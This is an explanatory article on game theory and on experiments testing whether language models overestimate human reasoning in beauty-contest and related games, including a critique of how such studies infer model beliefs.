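# What language models assume about the rationality of other players in strategic games

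## What does a player assume when it assumes that others are rational?

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome also depends on what other people decide, such as firms setting prices or countries negotiating a treaty. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the simple games that economists use to study people. Choosing well in most of these games requires some expectation about the other players, and a wrong expectation can lead to a bad choice even when the reasoning based on it is sound. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), for example, concluded that language models tend to assume their competitors are more sophisticated than human players assume theirs to be. Saying that a model "assumes" this means only that its moves, or the predictions it gives when asked, are consistent with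 it.

What the claim amounts to depends on the word "rational", which economists use more narrowly than everyday speech does.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of moves. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. In experiments it is usually money. In the invented game below, Ann and Ben choose at the same time, and Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

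| | Ben shares | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann invests** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann holds back** | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

A best response is the move that pays a player most, given what the others do or what she expects them to do. If Ann expects Ben to share, her best response is to invest, which brings her 4 instead of 3. If she expects him to keep, she should hold back and take 1 instead of 0. Ben's problem is easier, because keeping brings him one point more than sharing whatever Ann does. Keeping is his dominant strategy: a move that is at least as good as every other whatever the opponents do, and sometimes better. (Economists often say "weakly dominant" for this, and "strictly dominant" for a move like Ben's that is better in every case.)

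A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves, one per player, in which each move is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own move. In this game, the only equilibrium is for Ann to hold back and Ben to keep. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result, and here both would earn more if Ann invested and Ben shared.

In this theory, a rational player chooses a best response to her beliefs about the others, whatever those beliefs are. Ann can rationally invest if she trusts Ben or hold back if she doesn't, so an economist has to assume something about her beliefs to predict her move. If she believes that Ben is also rational and cares only about his own payoff, she expects him to keep, and she holds back.

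Ann needs only one layer of belief about the other player to make her choice. Other games need more layers, and the limiting case is common knowledge of rationality, in which everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) describes Nash equilibrium as resting on this assumption. That is a little too simple for games with several equilibria. Two drivers who must both keep left or both keep right can have common knowledge of rationality and still choose different sides. But in the game that this literature uses most, common knowledge of rationality leads to a single answer.

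### The beauty contest

John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment with a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that the other readers will like best. The laboratory version uses numbers instead of faces. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), all players choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The winning target is p times the mean of all the numbers chosen. The player whose number is closest to the target wins a fixed prize, and players who tie split it. Everyone knows p in advance, and it is usually 2/3.

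Someone who gives the others no thought might pick at random, or pick 50 because it is the middle. Someone who expects the others to do that expects a mean of about 50, so she should choose two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. If she expects the others to choose 33.3, she should choose 22.2, and so on. Each number corresponds to a different belief about the rest of the group.

| Choice | Belief about the other players |
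|---|---|
| 50 | None in particular |
| 33.3 | They do not reason about anyone else, and average 50 |
| 22.2 | They expect the others to average 50, and choose 33.3 |
| 14.8 | They expect the others to choose 33.3, and choose 22.2 |
| 9.9 | They expect the others to choose 22.2, and choose 14.8 |
| 0 | They have followed the argument to its end, and expect everyone else to have done so |

These figures leave out the small effect of a player's own number on the mean. In a group of 18, the exact best reply when the others average 50 is 32.7, not 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that people tried to work this out.

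Every player in the table who chooses 33.3 or less is rational in the economist's sense, because each is making the best response to what he or she believes. Their choices range from 33.3 to 0 only because they have different beliefs about other people.

Another route to 0 starts from the top of the scale and shows where common knowledge comes in. The mean cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and a rational player has no reason to go above that. If she believes that the others are rational as well, she expects none of them above 66.7 either, which puts the target at 44.4 or below. If she believes that they believe it of one another, the ceiling drops to 29.6. Each further layer of belief cuts off another third, and only 0 survives all of them. It is also the only Nash equilibrium. Wherever the highest number in the group is above 0, the target lies below it, and the player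 who chose it could improve his chances by going lower. (Where the rules allow only whole numbers, as Alekseenko and colleagues point out, everyone choosing 1 is a further equilibrium for p = 2/3.)

With two players, the lower number always wins. The mean is halfway between the two numbers, and the target is a fraction of the mean, so it falls below the halfway point and closer to the lower number. A player who chooses 0 against an opponent who chooses 50 faces a target of 16.7 and wins; if the opponent also chooses 0, they tie. Zero is therefore a dominant strategy, and a player who sees this can choose it without assuming anything about her opponent.

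With three players, 0 is no longer guaranteed to win. If the other two choose 30 and 60, a player who chooses 0 brings the mean to 30 and the target to 20, so the player at 30 wins. The player at 0 would have won by choosing 20. In a large group, the target stays close to two thirds of the others' average, so 0 wins only if most of them are near 0 too. Reinhard Selten, who shared the Nobel prize with John Nash, reportedly said that "game theory is for proving theorems, not for playing games", and ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* repeats the remark to warn readers tempted to answer 0.

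### Three models of imperfect players

Economists have several models of players who lack common knowledge of rationality. The simplest is the level-k model, which turns the table above into a theory of player types. A level-0 player does not reason about others. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and a level-2 player best-responds to level 1. In general, a level-k player takes k steps of reasoning and believes that everyone else takes exactly k−1. In the beauty contest, a level-k player chooses 50 × p^k.

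It is odd to believe that everyone else stands on the same rung, just below one's own. In the cognitive hierarchy model a player who takes k steps expects a mixture of people who take anything from 0 to k−1 steps. The proportions come from a Poisson distribution, a standard curve for counts, with one parameter τ (tau) for the average number of steps in the population. The share of j-step players that a k-step player expects is

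f_k(j) = (τ^j / j!) ÷ (sum of τ^m / m! for m from 0 to k−1),

and her choice is p times the average number that this mixture would choose. Kader and Lee give the case τ = 1.5, in which a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. With p = 2/3 the others then average 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she chooses 26.7, where the level-2 player chose 22.2.

The gap between the two models widens at higher levels. Level-k choices approach 0 as k grows. With τ = 1.5, cognitive hierarchy choices run 33.3, 26.7, 23.9, 22.8 and then level off at about 22.3. Even a player who can reason without limit chooses about 22.3 if it has a realistic idea of how many people can't. The cognitive hierarchy model with τ near 1.5 has fitted people's choices across a range of experimental games much better than Nash equilibrium does.

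Both models give players above the bottom rung perfect aim: whatever they believe, they find the best response to it. The third model, quantal response, drops that. Players choose better moves more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual logit form, the probability of a move a is

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(λ·u(b)) over all available moves b),

where u(a) is the payoff the player expects from a. The parameter λ (lambda) measures rationality in the sense of precision. At λ = 0 the player picks every move equally often, whatever it pays, and as λ grows the choice approaches a strict best response. In the game above, keeping is always worth one point more to Ben than sharing, so he keeps 50% of the time at λ = 0, 73% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. The number has no meaning apart from the payoffs, since doubling all of them has the same effect as doubling λ.

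A player's own λ can differ from the λ she attributes to others. In a quantal response equilibrium, everyone has correct expectations about how noisy the others are. A player who overestimates others' rationality expects their λ to be higher than it is. In the other two models, she expects too high a level or too many steps. Overestimating λ is a different mistake from overestimating level or steps, because someone who thinks only one step ahead but never makes an error has a low level and a high λ.

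### How people play

In Nagel's experiment, 48 people played with p = 1/2 and 67 with p = 2/3, in groups of 15 to 18. The prize was 20 German marks (about $13) a round. In the first round, the mean choice was 27.05 for p = 1/2 and 36.73 for p = 2/3. Nobody chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps down from 50, and 6 to 10% were at three steps or more.

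Multiplying the mean guesses by p gives winning targets of about 13.5 for p = 1/2 and 24.5 for p = 2/3. Both are near the second step, which is 12.5 for p = 1/2 and 22.2 for p = 2/3, and Nagel remarks that many participants were playing "approximately optimally, given the behavior of the others". A player who assumed common knowledge of rationality and guessed 0 would have lost to them.

Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. Choices fell steadily, and by the fourth round with p = 1/2 more than half were below 1, though only three of the 48 participants chose 0. Nagel measured each choice from the previous round's mean and found that the most common depth of reasoning stayed at about two steps throughout. Choices fell because people reasoned from a lower starting point each round, not because they learned to think further ahead.

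Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, removed the need for beliefs about others by cutting the group to two. They compared undergraduates with the audiences of academic conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions. Only 10% of the students chose 0, the number that cannot lose, and 37% of the conference audiences did. The mean choices, as Alekseenko and colleagues report them, were these:

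| | Two players | 18 players |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 29 |
| Conference audiences | 22 | 19 |

A player who understood both games would choose 0 in the first and something well above 0 in the second. Both averages were instead higher in the first game than in the second, although the difference was not statistically significant for the conference audiences. Most of these professionals did not choose 0 in the first game, even though it guaranteed them at least half the prize.

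A person who chooses 22 in the large-group contest may be unable to think beyond two steps, or she may have followed the whole argument and chosen 22 because she expected that others would not. Her choice alone does not show which explanation is right. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, used the two-player game to separate the two, because 0 is a dominant strategy there and doubt about an opponent is no reason to avoid it. Of 132 first-year students in Barcelona who started with that game, 13 chose 0 in the first round. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that limited reasoning, more than doubt about other people's reasoning, also explains the high numbers in large groups.

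Other evidence suggests a larger role for doubt about other players. The same paper cites an analysis of comments from newspaper readers who had entered a large public beauty contest. Almost half of those who commented had worked out that 0 was the equilibrium, and 80% of these chose something else because they expected other entrants not to choose it. Readers who chose to comment are not a random sample, and they had more time than students in a laboratory. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked the eye movements of 39 students as they looked along a line of numbers before choosing. In many cases, the students looked at low numbers and then came back to one that looks like level 1 or level 2. Looking at a low number is weak evidence that a student reasoned her way to it, but it does suggest that some players who seemed to reason only a step or two were adjusting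 for how they expected others to play. There are probably both players who reason only a few steps and players who reason further but doubt that others will, with the first kind more common among students who are new to the game.

### Rational and cooperative are different assumptions

So far the other players have wanted only to win, and the doubt has been about how well they reason. A player can also have a view about what the others want. She may expect them to be cooperative, giving some weight to her payoff as well as their own, or fair, disliking unequal outcomes. In the game between Ann and Ben, expecting cooperation or fairness leads to the opposite move from expecting rationality, though people and papers sometimes treat all three as thinking well of others.

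If Ann assumes that Ben reasons well about his own interest, she expects him to keep, so she holds back. If she assumes that he is cooperative, she expects him to share, so she invests. She expects to earn more by investing exactly when she thinks Ben is more likely to share than to keep. She will be too cautious if she overestimates his self-interested reasoning, and too trusting if she overestimates his goodwill.

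Expecting Ben to cooperate is also different from expecting him to reason badly. Under quantal response, a careless Ben sometimes shares by accident, but never more than half the time, which is how often he shares at λ = 0, where he chooses at random. So if Ann thinks Ben is more likely to share than to keep, she must believe that he wants something besides his own points. He can still be entirely rational. If he values each of Ann's points at more than half a point of his own, sharing is his best move whatever she does. When economists predict that a "rational" player will keep, they implicitly assume that the player is selfish as well as good at reasoning.

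In some games, a player's assumptions about others do not affect her own move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. A player who cares only about her own payoff therefore defects whether she expects a calculating opponent to defect or a generous one to cooperate.

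The beauty contest can also hide the difference. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-person contest with p = 2/3, once against other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT (version 3.5) and Claude (version 2). The students chose lower numbers against the models, averaging 23 compared with 29 against people, and more of them chose 0. Those who chose 0 explained that they expected the models to be able to reason and willing to cooperate. Three players who all choose 0 split the prize equally, so the choice fits either belief. Both models had actually chosen 50. The students who chose 0 had therefore misjudged their opponents, but they still won because the target was 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

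## How can an experiment show what a language model assumes about other players?

Some students chose 0 against language models, which was consistent with more than one belief about their opponents. A language model's move is at least as ambiguous, because the model may not have been computing a best response.

### One guess of 22

Suppose a model plays a beauty contest with p = 2/3 in a large group and chooses 22. If 22 is its best response, it expects the others to choose 33 on average, because 22 divided by 2/3 is 33. This is the model's implied belief, the expectation about others that would make its choice a best response.

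The model may instead be choosing as a typical person would, since numbers near 22 are among the most common human answers. Or it may be repeating a number from its training data. Explanations of the game usually list 50, 33.3 and 22.2, so a model trained on them can answer 22 without assuming anything about the other players.

Some models' guesses look like stock answers. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025), 28 models played "guess 2/3 of the average" against opponents described as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". Each model answered 50 times per description. For all three descriptions, the median guess was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the first three numbers in the textbook explanation of the game, although a model that expected every kind of opponent to average 33 would also guess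 22 each time.

Even if 22 is a best response, it reveals only the average the model expects from the other players. They would average 33 if they all reasoned one step and chose 33, but also if two thirds of them chose 50 without reasoning about anyone and the other third reasoned to the end and chose 0. The average implied by a guess also depends on the size of the group. With three players, a guess of 22 hits the target exactly if the other two average 38.5, because the model's own low number pulls the mean down. Kim's prompts gave no group size, so anyone who converts those guesses into beliefs has to assume one.

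In some games, a move reveals even less, because players who reason to different depths can make the same one. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about the opponent, claims some bundle, the level-1 reply is to claim everything else. The level-2 reply to that is the original bundle, so the level-0 and level-2 players make the same claim. To infer depth from moves, a researcher needs a game in which every level up to the highest one tested leads to a different move.

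Zhang and Sarkar built games that meet this condition and that models are unlikely to have seen. In one, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each player earns points equal to their own number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's number and 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. Starting from 20, the successive best responses are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. The sequence jumps upwards twice, so a model can't follow it by subtracting the same amount at each step.

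Unfamiliar games make better tests because models may know the answers to familiar ones. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Nie and colleagues (2026) in which models' performance fell sharply when randomly generated payoffs replaced well-known games. In their own main test, Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply the opponent reasons, so the test measured whether the models could use that information, not what they would assume without it.

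### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and probing its activations

A researcher can ask the model what average it expects. This stated belief can correct a wrong inference from the model's guess. If a model predicts an average of 45, its best response is 30, two-thirds of that average. If it guesses 22 instead, the guess alone would suggest that it expected an average of 33. The model actually has a belief-action gap, which means it failed to choose the best response to its own belief.

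Asking a model what it expects the other players to do before it moves may lead it to consider them when it otherwise wouldn't have. If the question comes afterwards, the model can produce whatever expectation fits the number it has already given. Asking in a separate conversation avoids both problems, but then the stated expectation may have played no part in the move.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, often states what it expects other players to do, even when the prompt doesn't ask. Kim asked for the reasoning before the guess so that it could influence the guess, but inferred the models' beliefs from the guesses alone. Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and scored the chain of thought and the move separately. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to extract the expected opponent move from each chain of thought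 without seeing the move that followed. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, the depth in the chain of thought nearly matched the depth of the move at all ten levels.

That agreement doesn't show that the text caused the move. Zhang and Sarkar note that earlier studies found that models often act on features of the prompt that their explanations never mention, or explain answers they had already chosen. The text and the move can also disagree. When the models had to infer the opponent's depth from a record of past moves, they identified the deepest opponent almost perfectly but played the level-0 move in 64 of 80 trials.

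Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of relying on its words. To do this, they train a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from the activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to predict facts such as an opponent's hidden card from the activations just before the move. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Probing requires access to the activations, which companies don't provide for models such as GPT-5, so Sobotka and colleagues used the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

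One definition of an internal belief is the most accurate information that a linear formula, called a probe, can extract from the model's activations at the moment of choice. This information can be present without affecting the move. A probe of this kind is also poor at detecting a constant bias. Suppose the activations encode an expected average that is always 15 points too low. A probe trained to predict the true average would learn to add the 15 points back, and the model would appear to judge people correctly.

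### Simulating people and competing against them

None of these methods helps if the model was doing a different task from the one the researcher intended. It might have been simulating a person, which means choosing as a person would, or competing, which means choosing what does best against people. A model that perfectly imitated the players in Nagel's first round with p = 2/3 would average 36.7, while one that perfectly predicted their choices and played to win would choose about 24.5. Both models would have the same accurate beliefs about people, so a model that guesses lower than people do has not necessarily misjudged them.

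*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a model simulates people separately from how well it competes against them. For simulation, it measures the distance between the model's moves and those of real players across nine roles in economic games, including the beauty contest. For competition, it counts how often the model wins beauty contests against recorded human players. The model closest to people, a small one fine-tuned on social-science data, had a distance of 16.3 and won only 2% of its contests. GPT-4.1 was much further from people, at 27.5, but tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the best win rate, 17%. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. Whether 17% is poor depends on group size, since a player no better than the rest would win about 10% of the time in a group of ten.

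However, the simulation task doesn't clearly separate simulating people from playing well. Huang and colleagues show the model the rules of a game and ask for its first-round move. A model can reasonably interpret this as a request to play well, and it will then score badly at simulation even if it could predict exactly how people play.

A single sentence about the opponents can have a similar effect. Suppose a researcher tells the model that it has the same skills as the other players. If the model can work out the equilibrium, it now has a reason to think that the others can too, and 0 becomes a sensible choice. Choosing 0 would then be weak evidence of what the model assumes about people, because the expectation came from the prompt. The model could also treat the sentence as a role to play and choose as an ordinary participant would.

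Leaving out the prize makes it unclear what counts as doing well. Barak and Costa-Gomes told their students that the winner would receive £3 and that tied winners would split it. Kim asked models to maximise their chances of winning but named no prize and didn't explain what a tie was worth. If a tie counts as a full win, players who all choose the same number do as well as possible, but if they have to split a prize, each gets only a fraction of it. If the prompt also doesn't tell the model to win, the model may treat the game as a textbook problem and answer with the equilibrium. Stating a prize makes the goal clear, although it doesn't motivate a model the way money motivates a student.

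### An audit of fitted rationality

Some studies summarise many moves in one number, the λ of quantal response, which measures how reliably a player chooses moves with higher payoffs. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) examined how well such measures support conclusions, and corrected the first version of their study after checking it against the raw transcripts. The data, from February 2026, cover 1,855 games among seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models played a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a word-matching game and a game of giving clues. A sealed-bid auction served as a control.

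Choices can identify λ only if at least two of the available moves have different expected payoffs. Quantal response predicts that a player will choose moves with equal expected payoffs equally often, whatever λ is. Expected payoffs depend on what the player believes about the others. In the game between Ann and Ben, if Ann thinks Ben will share with probability q, investing is worth 2q − 1 points more to her than holding back, and how often she invests depends on λ(2q − 1). If she invests 73% of the time, that product is 1. She could be certain that Ben will share and have a λ of 1, or she could think the chance is 75% and have a λ of 2. This frequency alone isn't enough to tell which, so a researcher has to measure her belief separately, vary the payoffs, or assume a belief.

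In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. To calculate λ, they assumed that every model starts out expecting a 40% chance of a challenge and then updates that estimate by a fixed rule. They disclose that the payoffs in this calculation came from an earlier description of the game and didn't match the ones the models had played for. λ measures how closely a model's choices follow the formula based on these assumed expectations and payoffs, and they don't treat it as a measure of the model's rationality.

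For the same reason, they withdrew their first version's comparison with human values of λ. That comparison had two other problems. First, λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so its values from games with different payoffs aren't comparable. Second, language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they pick less likely words. Raising it makes their moves more random, as a lower λ does, and the moves alone don't show how much of the randomness comes from each. Adjusting for the size of the payoffs solves the first problem but not the second.

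In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ was 0 for all six models with usable data. A λ of 0 would normally mean random play, but about nine in ten valid answers were cooperative. The most likely explanation is that the formula gave defection the higher payoff and so could not account for cooperation. In the bluffing game, a single fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. Even a reliable λ would describe the model's own precision, not the precision it expects of other players.

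The audit also found that the software had filled in a default move when a model returned no answer. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), and some models used them all on hidden reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was defection, and it replaced 78% of Kimi K2's answers. The first version had described the result as strategic timing. In the auction the default was the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer looked perfectly rational.

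Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested two models with reworded rules, and the wording greatly changed how often one of them bluffed. Under the original rules, GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the rounds in which it held a low number. When the rules described the same incentives more formally or more briefly, it bluffed in 65 to 67% of those rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under every wording. Only the original rules used the word "bluff", which may explain part of the change in GPT-4o-mini.

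### What a study must show

Before "the model overestimates people" follows from a study's data, the study should show that:

1. The model was trying to win against people. The prompt should give the group size, the prize and the rule for ties, and shouldn't suggest how skilled the opponents are.
2. The recorded moves are the model's own answers, and they hold up when the researchers reword the rules. They should also change sensibly with p: a model that still answers 22 when p is 1/2 may be repeating a number.
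3. The model expects what its moves imply. A stated prediction should point the same way, and the move should be a best response to it.
4. The expectation is wrong about the people in question. An expected average of 33 is slightly too low for Nagel's participants and far too high for the conference audiences who averaged 19.
5. The error concerns how well people reason, not what they want.

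## Do language models expect too much reasoning from people in the beauty contest?

The claim that language models overestimate people reached the news through HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, a press release about the study by Alekseenko and colleagues. The university reported that models such as ChatGPT and Claude often end up "playing 'too smart' and losing" because they expect more logic from people than people show. The study didn't count wins or losses, but readers can work out from its numbers which guesses would have done well. Compared with those, the models guessed too low in some games, too high in others and about right in a few.

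### Sixteen old experiments with a new player

Alekseenko and colleagues asked language models to choose a number in each of 16 versions of the beauty contest that other researchers had run with people. Two versions come from Nagel's first study and four from Grosskopf and Nagel's comparison of students with conference audiences. The rest come from Duffy and Nagel (1997), Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2012) and Castagnetti and colleagues (2023).

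| Human study | Players | p | What differed between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | 18 | 1/2 or 2/3 | The fraction p |
| Duffy and Nagel | 16 | 1/2 | Target based on the mean, the median or the highest number |
| Grosskopf and Nagel | 2 or 18 | 2/3 | Group size; students or conference audiences |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues | 24 | 1/2 or 2/3 | The fraction p; high or low scores on a cognitive reflection test |
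| Castagnetti and colleagues | 3 | 0.7 | Angry, sad or neutral players |

A cognitive reflection test consists of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, so a high score suggests that someone checks her first impression before answering.

Each prompt gave the model the group size, the rule for the target and a description of the opponents. It also placed the model in the same group as those opponents, with the words "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." The model then chose a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained its choice. Each of the five models answered every question 50 times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 4,000 answers.

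Alekseenko and colleagues had only models play, and compared their average guesses with the averages of people who had played years earlier. They added the sentence about equal skills because a model has to learn from the prompt who it is supposed to be, whereas someone at a game theory conference already knows who she is. Such a sentence can itself push a model's guess towards 0. The prompt also didn't mention a prize, which the paper lists as a limitation.

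The first version of the study tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.1 8B. Alekseenko and colleagues published the second version in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2025. It kept the two OpenAI models and replaced the others with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. All of the models in both versions are now at least a generation old.

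### Any good guess is lower than the human average

In Nagel's game with p = 1/2, the students averaged 27.05, while four of the five models from 2024 (all but Llama) averaged between 10.3 and 16.9. The gap was similar in the other games, and Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that language models "tend to see competitors as more sophisticated agents than human players do".

However, anyone who plays to win should guess below the human average, because the target is only a fraction of it. The study tested whether each model's average guess differed significantly from the people's average. A model that guessed 13 every time would have played almost perfectly in Nagel's game with p = 1/2, yet it would have failed that test more clearly than any real model did. The test is suited to finding out whether models can stand in for people in experiments, which was one of the study's main questions,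 but it can't show whether the models misjudged people.

The comparison with what "human players do" is also a weak test, because a model can expect more reasoning from people than people expect from one another and still be right. Nagel's students guessed 27.05 on average with p = 1/2 and 36.73 with p = 2/3. If they were all making best responses, they expected the others to average about 56 in both cases, far above the actual averages. Many students were probably not working out a best response at all, but if their guesses do reflect their beliefs, they expected far too little reasoning from one another.

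### The guess that would have won

A fairer standard is the guess that would have hit the winning target exactly. Suppose that a model joins 17 people whose numbers average M, and guesses g. The mean of all 18 numbers is (17M + g) ÷ 18, and the target is p times that. The guess hits the target when

g = p × (17M + g) ÷ 18, which gives g = 17pM ÷ (18 − p).

A model playing against Nagel's students would hit the target exactly by guessing 13.1 when p = 1/2 and 24.0 when p = 2/3. These guesses are slightly below p times the students' average because the model's own guess also counts toward the group average. The calculation assumes 18 players. Nagel's groups had 15 to 18, but using 15 changes the results by only about 0.1.

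The study gives human averages for an 18-player group in four of its scenarios. The table shows each 2024 model's average guess, with its distance from the winning guess in brackets. The averages come from the study, but the winning guesses and distances are calculated from its unrounded figures using the formula above.

| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students, p = 2/3 | Game theory audiences, p = 2/3 |
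|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| **Winning guess** | **13.1** | **24.0** | **19.2** | **12.4** |
| GPT-4o | 16.9 (+3.8) | 21.2 (−2.9) | 23.7 (+4.5) | 5.9 (−6.5) |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7 (+1.6) | 18.0 (−6.0) | 22.6 (+3.5) | 4.1 (−8.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 (−2.9) | 17.8 (−6.3) | 22.8 (+3.6) | 7.4 (−5.0) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.4 (+0.3) | 9.8 (−14.2) | 13.5 (−5.7) | 2.7 (−9.7) |
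| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.1 (+29.0) | 35.7 (+11.7) | 41.8 (+22.7) | 37.8 (+25.4) |

Half of the 20 averages are below the winning guess and half are above it. Four of the high ones belong to Llama 3.1 8B, which guessed far too high in every game. The other four models' averages were too low in ten cases and too high in six.

Small distances in this table mean little because the human averages come from small samples. If we assume a standard deviation of about 20 for the guesses in Nagel's groups of 48 and 67 participants, chance could easily move the winning guess by 3 points in either direction. So GPT-4o may have judged Nagel's students correctly when it guessed 21.2 against them with p = 2/3, but Gemini's guess of 9.8 is too low for chance to explain.

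The second and third columns describe the same game, played against students, with 18 players and p = 2/3. Nagel's students averaged 36.7 and Grosskopf and Nagel's first-year students 29.3, a difference that a model had no reason to expect from the descriptions. All five models guessed higher against the first-year students, which is sensible if first-years reason less than other students. Because these first-years had in fact chosen lower numbers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet guessed too low against Nagel's students and too high against the first-years. Averaged over the two groups, GPT-4o was 0.8 above the winning guess and the other two were 1.3 below it, so these three models had a reasonable idea of how students play.

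Against the game theory audiences, however, every model except Llama guessed between 5 and 10 points too low, so if the models were playing to win, they expected too much reasoning from the experts.

Few averages are available for the newer models. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, gives some of those from the published version. In Nagel's game with p = 1/2, the winning guess was about 13.1. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.72 and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00. With p = 2/3, the five models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, all below the winning guess of 24.0.

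### Why averages don't give win rates

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best average in the first column of the table, only 0.3 from the winning guess, but its 50 guesses had a standard deviation of 19.5. Since no guess can be below 0, many must have been well below 13 and a few far above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was 2.9 points too low, but its standard deviation was only 3.1, so most of its guesses were fairly close to the target.

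The root-mean-square distance from the winning guess combines the error of the average guess with the scatter around that average. The study's means and standard deviations are enough to calculate it.

| | Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | First-year students, p = 2/3 | Game theory audiences, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
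| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 | 16.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |

The same measure for the human players is at least as large as the distance between their average guess and the winning guess. That distance was 13.9, 12.7 and 10.1 points in the three student games. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored lower than this in all three games, so they were typically closer to the winning guess than the students were. For the game theory audiences, the distance was 6.6 points, and we can't tell from this comparison whether the models or the people were closer.

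Even these figures aren't enough to calculate how often a model would win, because they are averages and don't show how many people choose numbers near the target. A guess wins outright only if none of the 17 people is closer to the target. If each person has a 10% chance of being closer, the model wins about 17% of the time, but if that chance is 20%, it wins about 2% of the time. An ordinary player among 18 wins 5.6% of contests, so a model could lose most of its contests and still do much better than people. Measuring win rates requires running contests against recorded human choices, as in *BehaviorBench*.

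### Models exaggerate the differences between groups

Alekseenko and colleagues emphasise how well the models adapted to their opponents. Apart from Llama, all the 2024 models chose lower numbers against conference audiences than against students. People in those groups differ in the same direction, but not by the same amount. The table converts the models' average guesses in the 18-player games into implied beliefs about the human average.

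| | First-year students | Game theory audiences |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual human average** | **29.3** | **19.0** |
| Implied by GPT-4o's guesses | 36.2 | 9.0 |
| Implied by GPT-4o mini's guesses | 34.6 | 6.3 |
| Implied by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses | 34.8 | 11.3 |
| Implied by Gemini 1.5 Flash's guesses | 20.6 | 4.2 |

The students' and game theorists' guesses were about 10 points apart, but the models' guesses imply differences of 16 to 28 points. Three of the four models assumed too little reasoning from the students and too much from the game theorists, as if they were relying on a stereotype of each group.

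Castagnetti and colleagues found that angry people chose higher numbers than a neutral group, while sadness made no significant difference. The 2024 models also guessed higher in the angry condition. But sadness raised Gemini's average from 7.2 in the neutral condition to 25.9, GPT-4o's from 22.2 to 31.0, and Claude's by about 4 points. Only GPT-4o mini and Llama stayed close to their neutral guesses, as people had.

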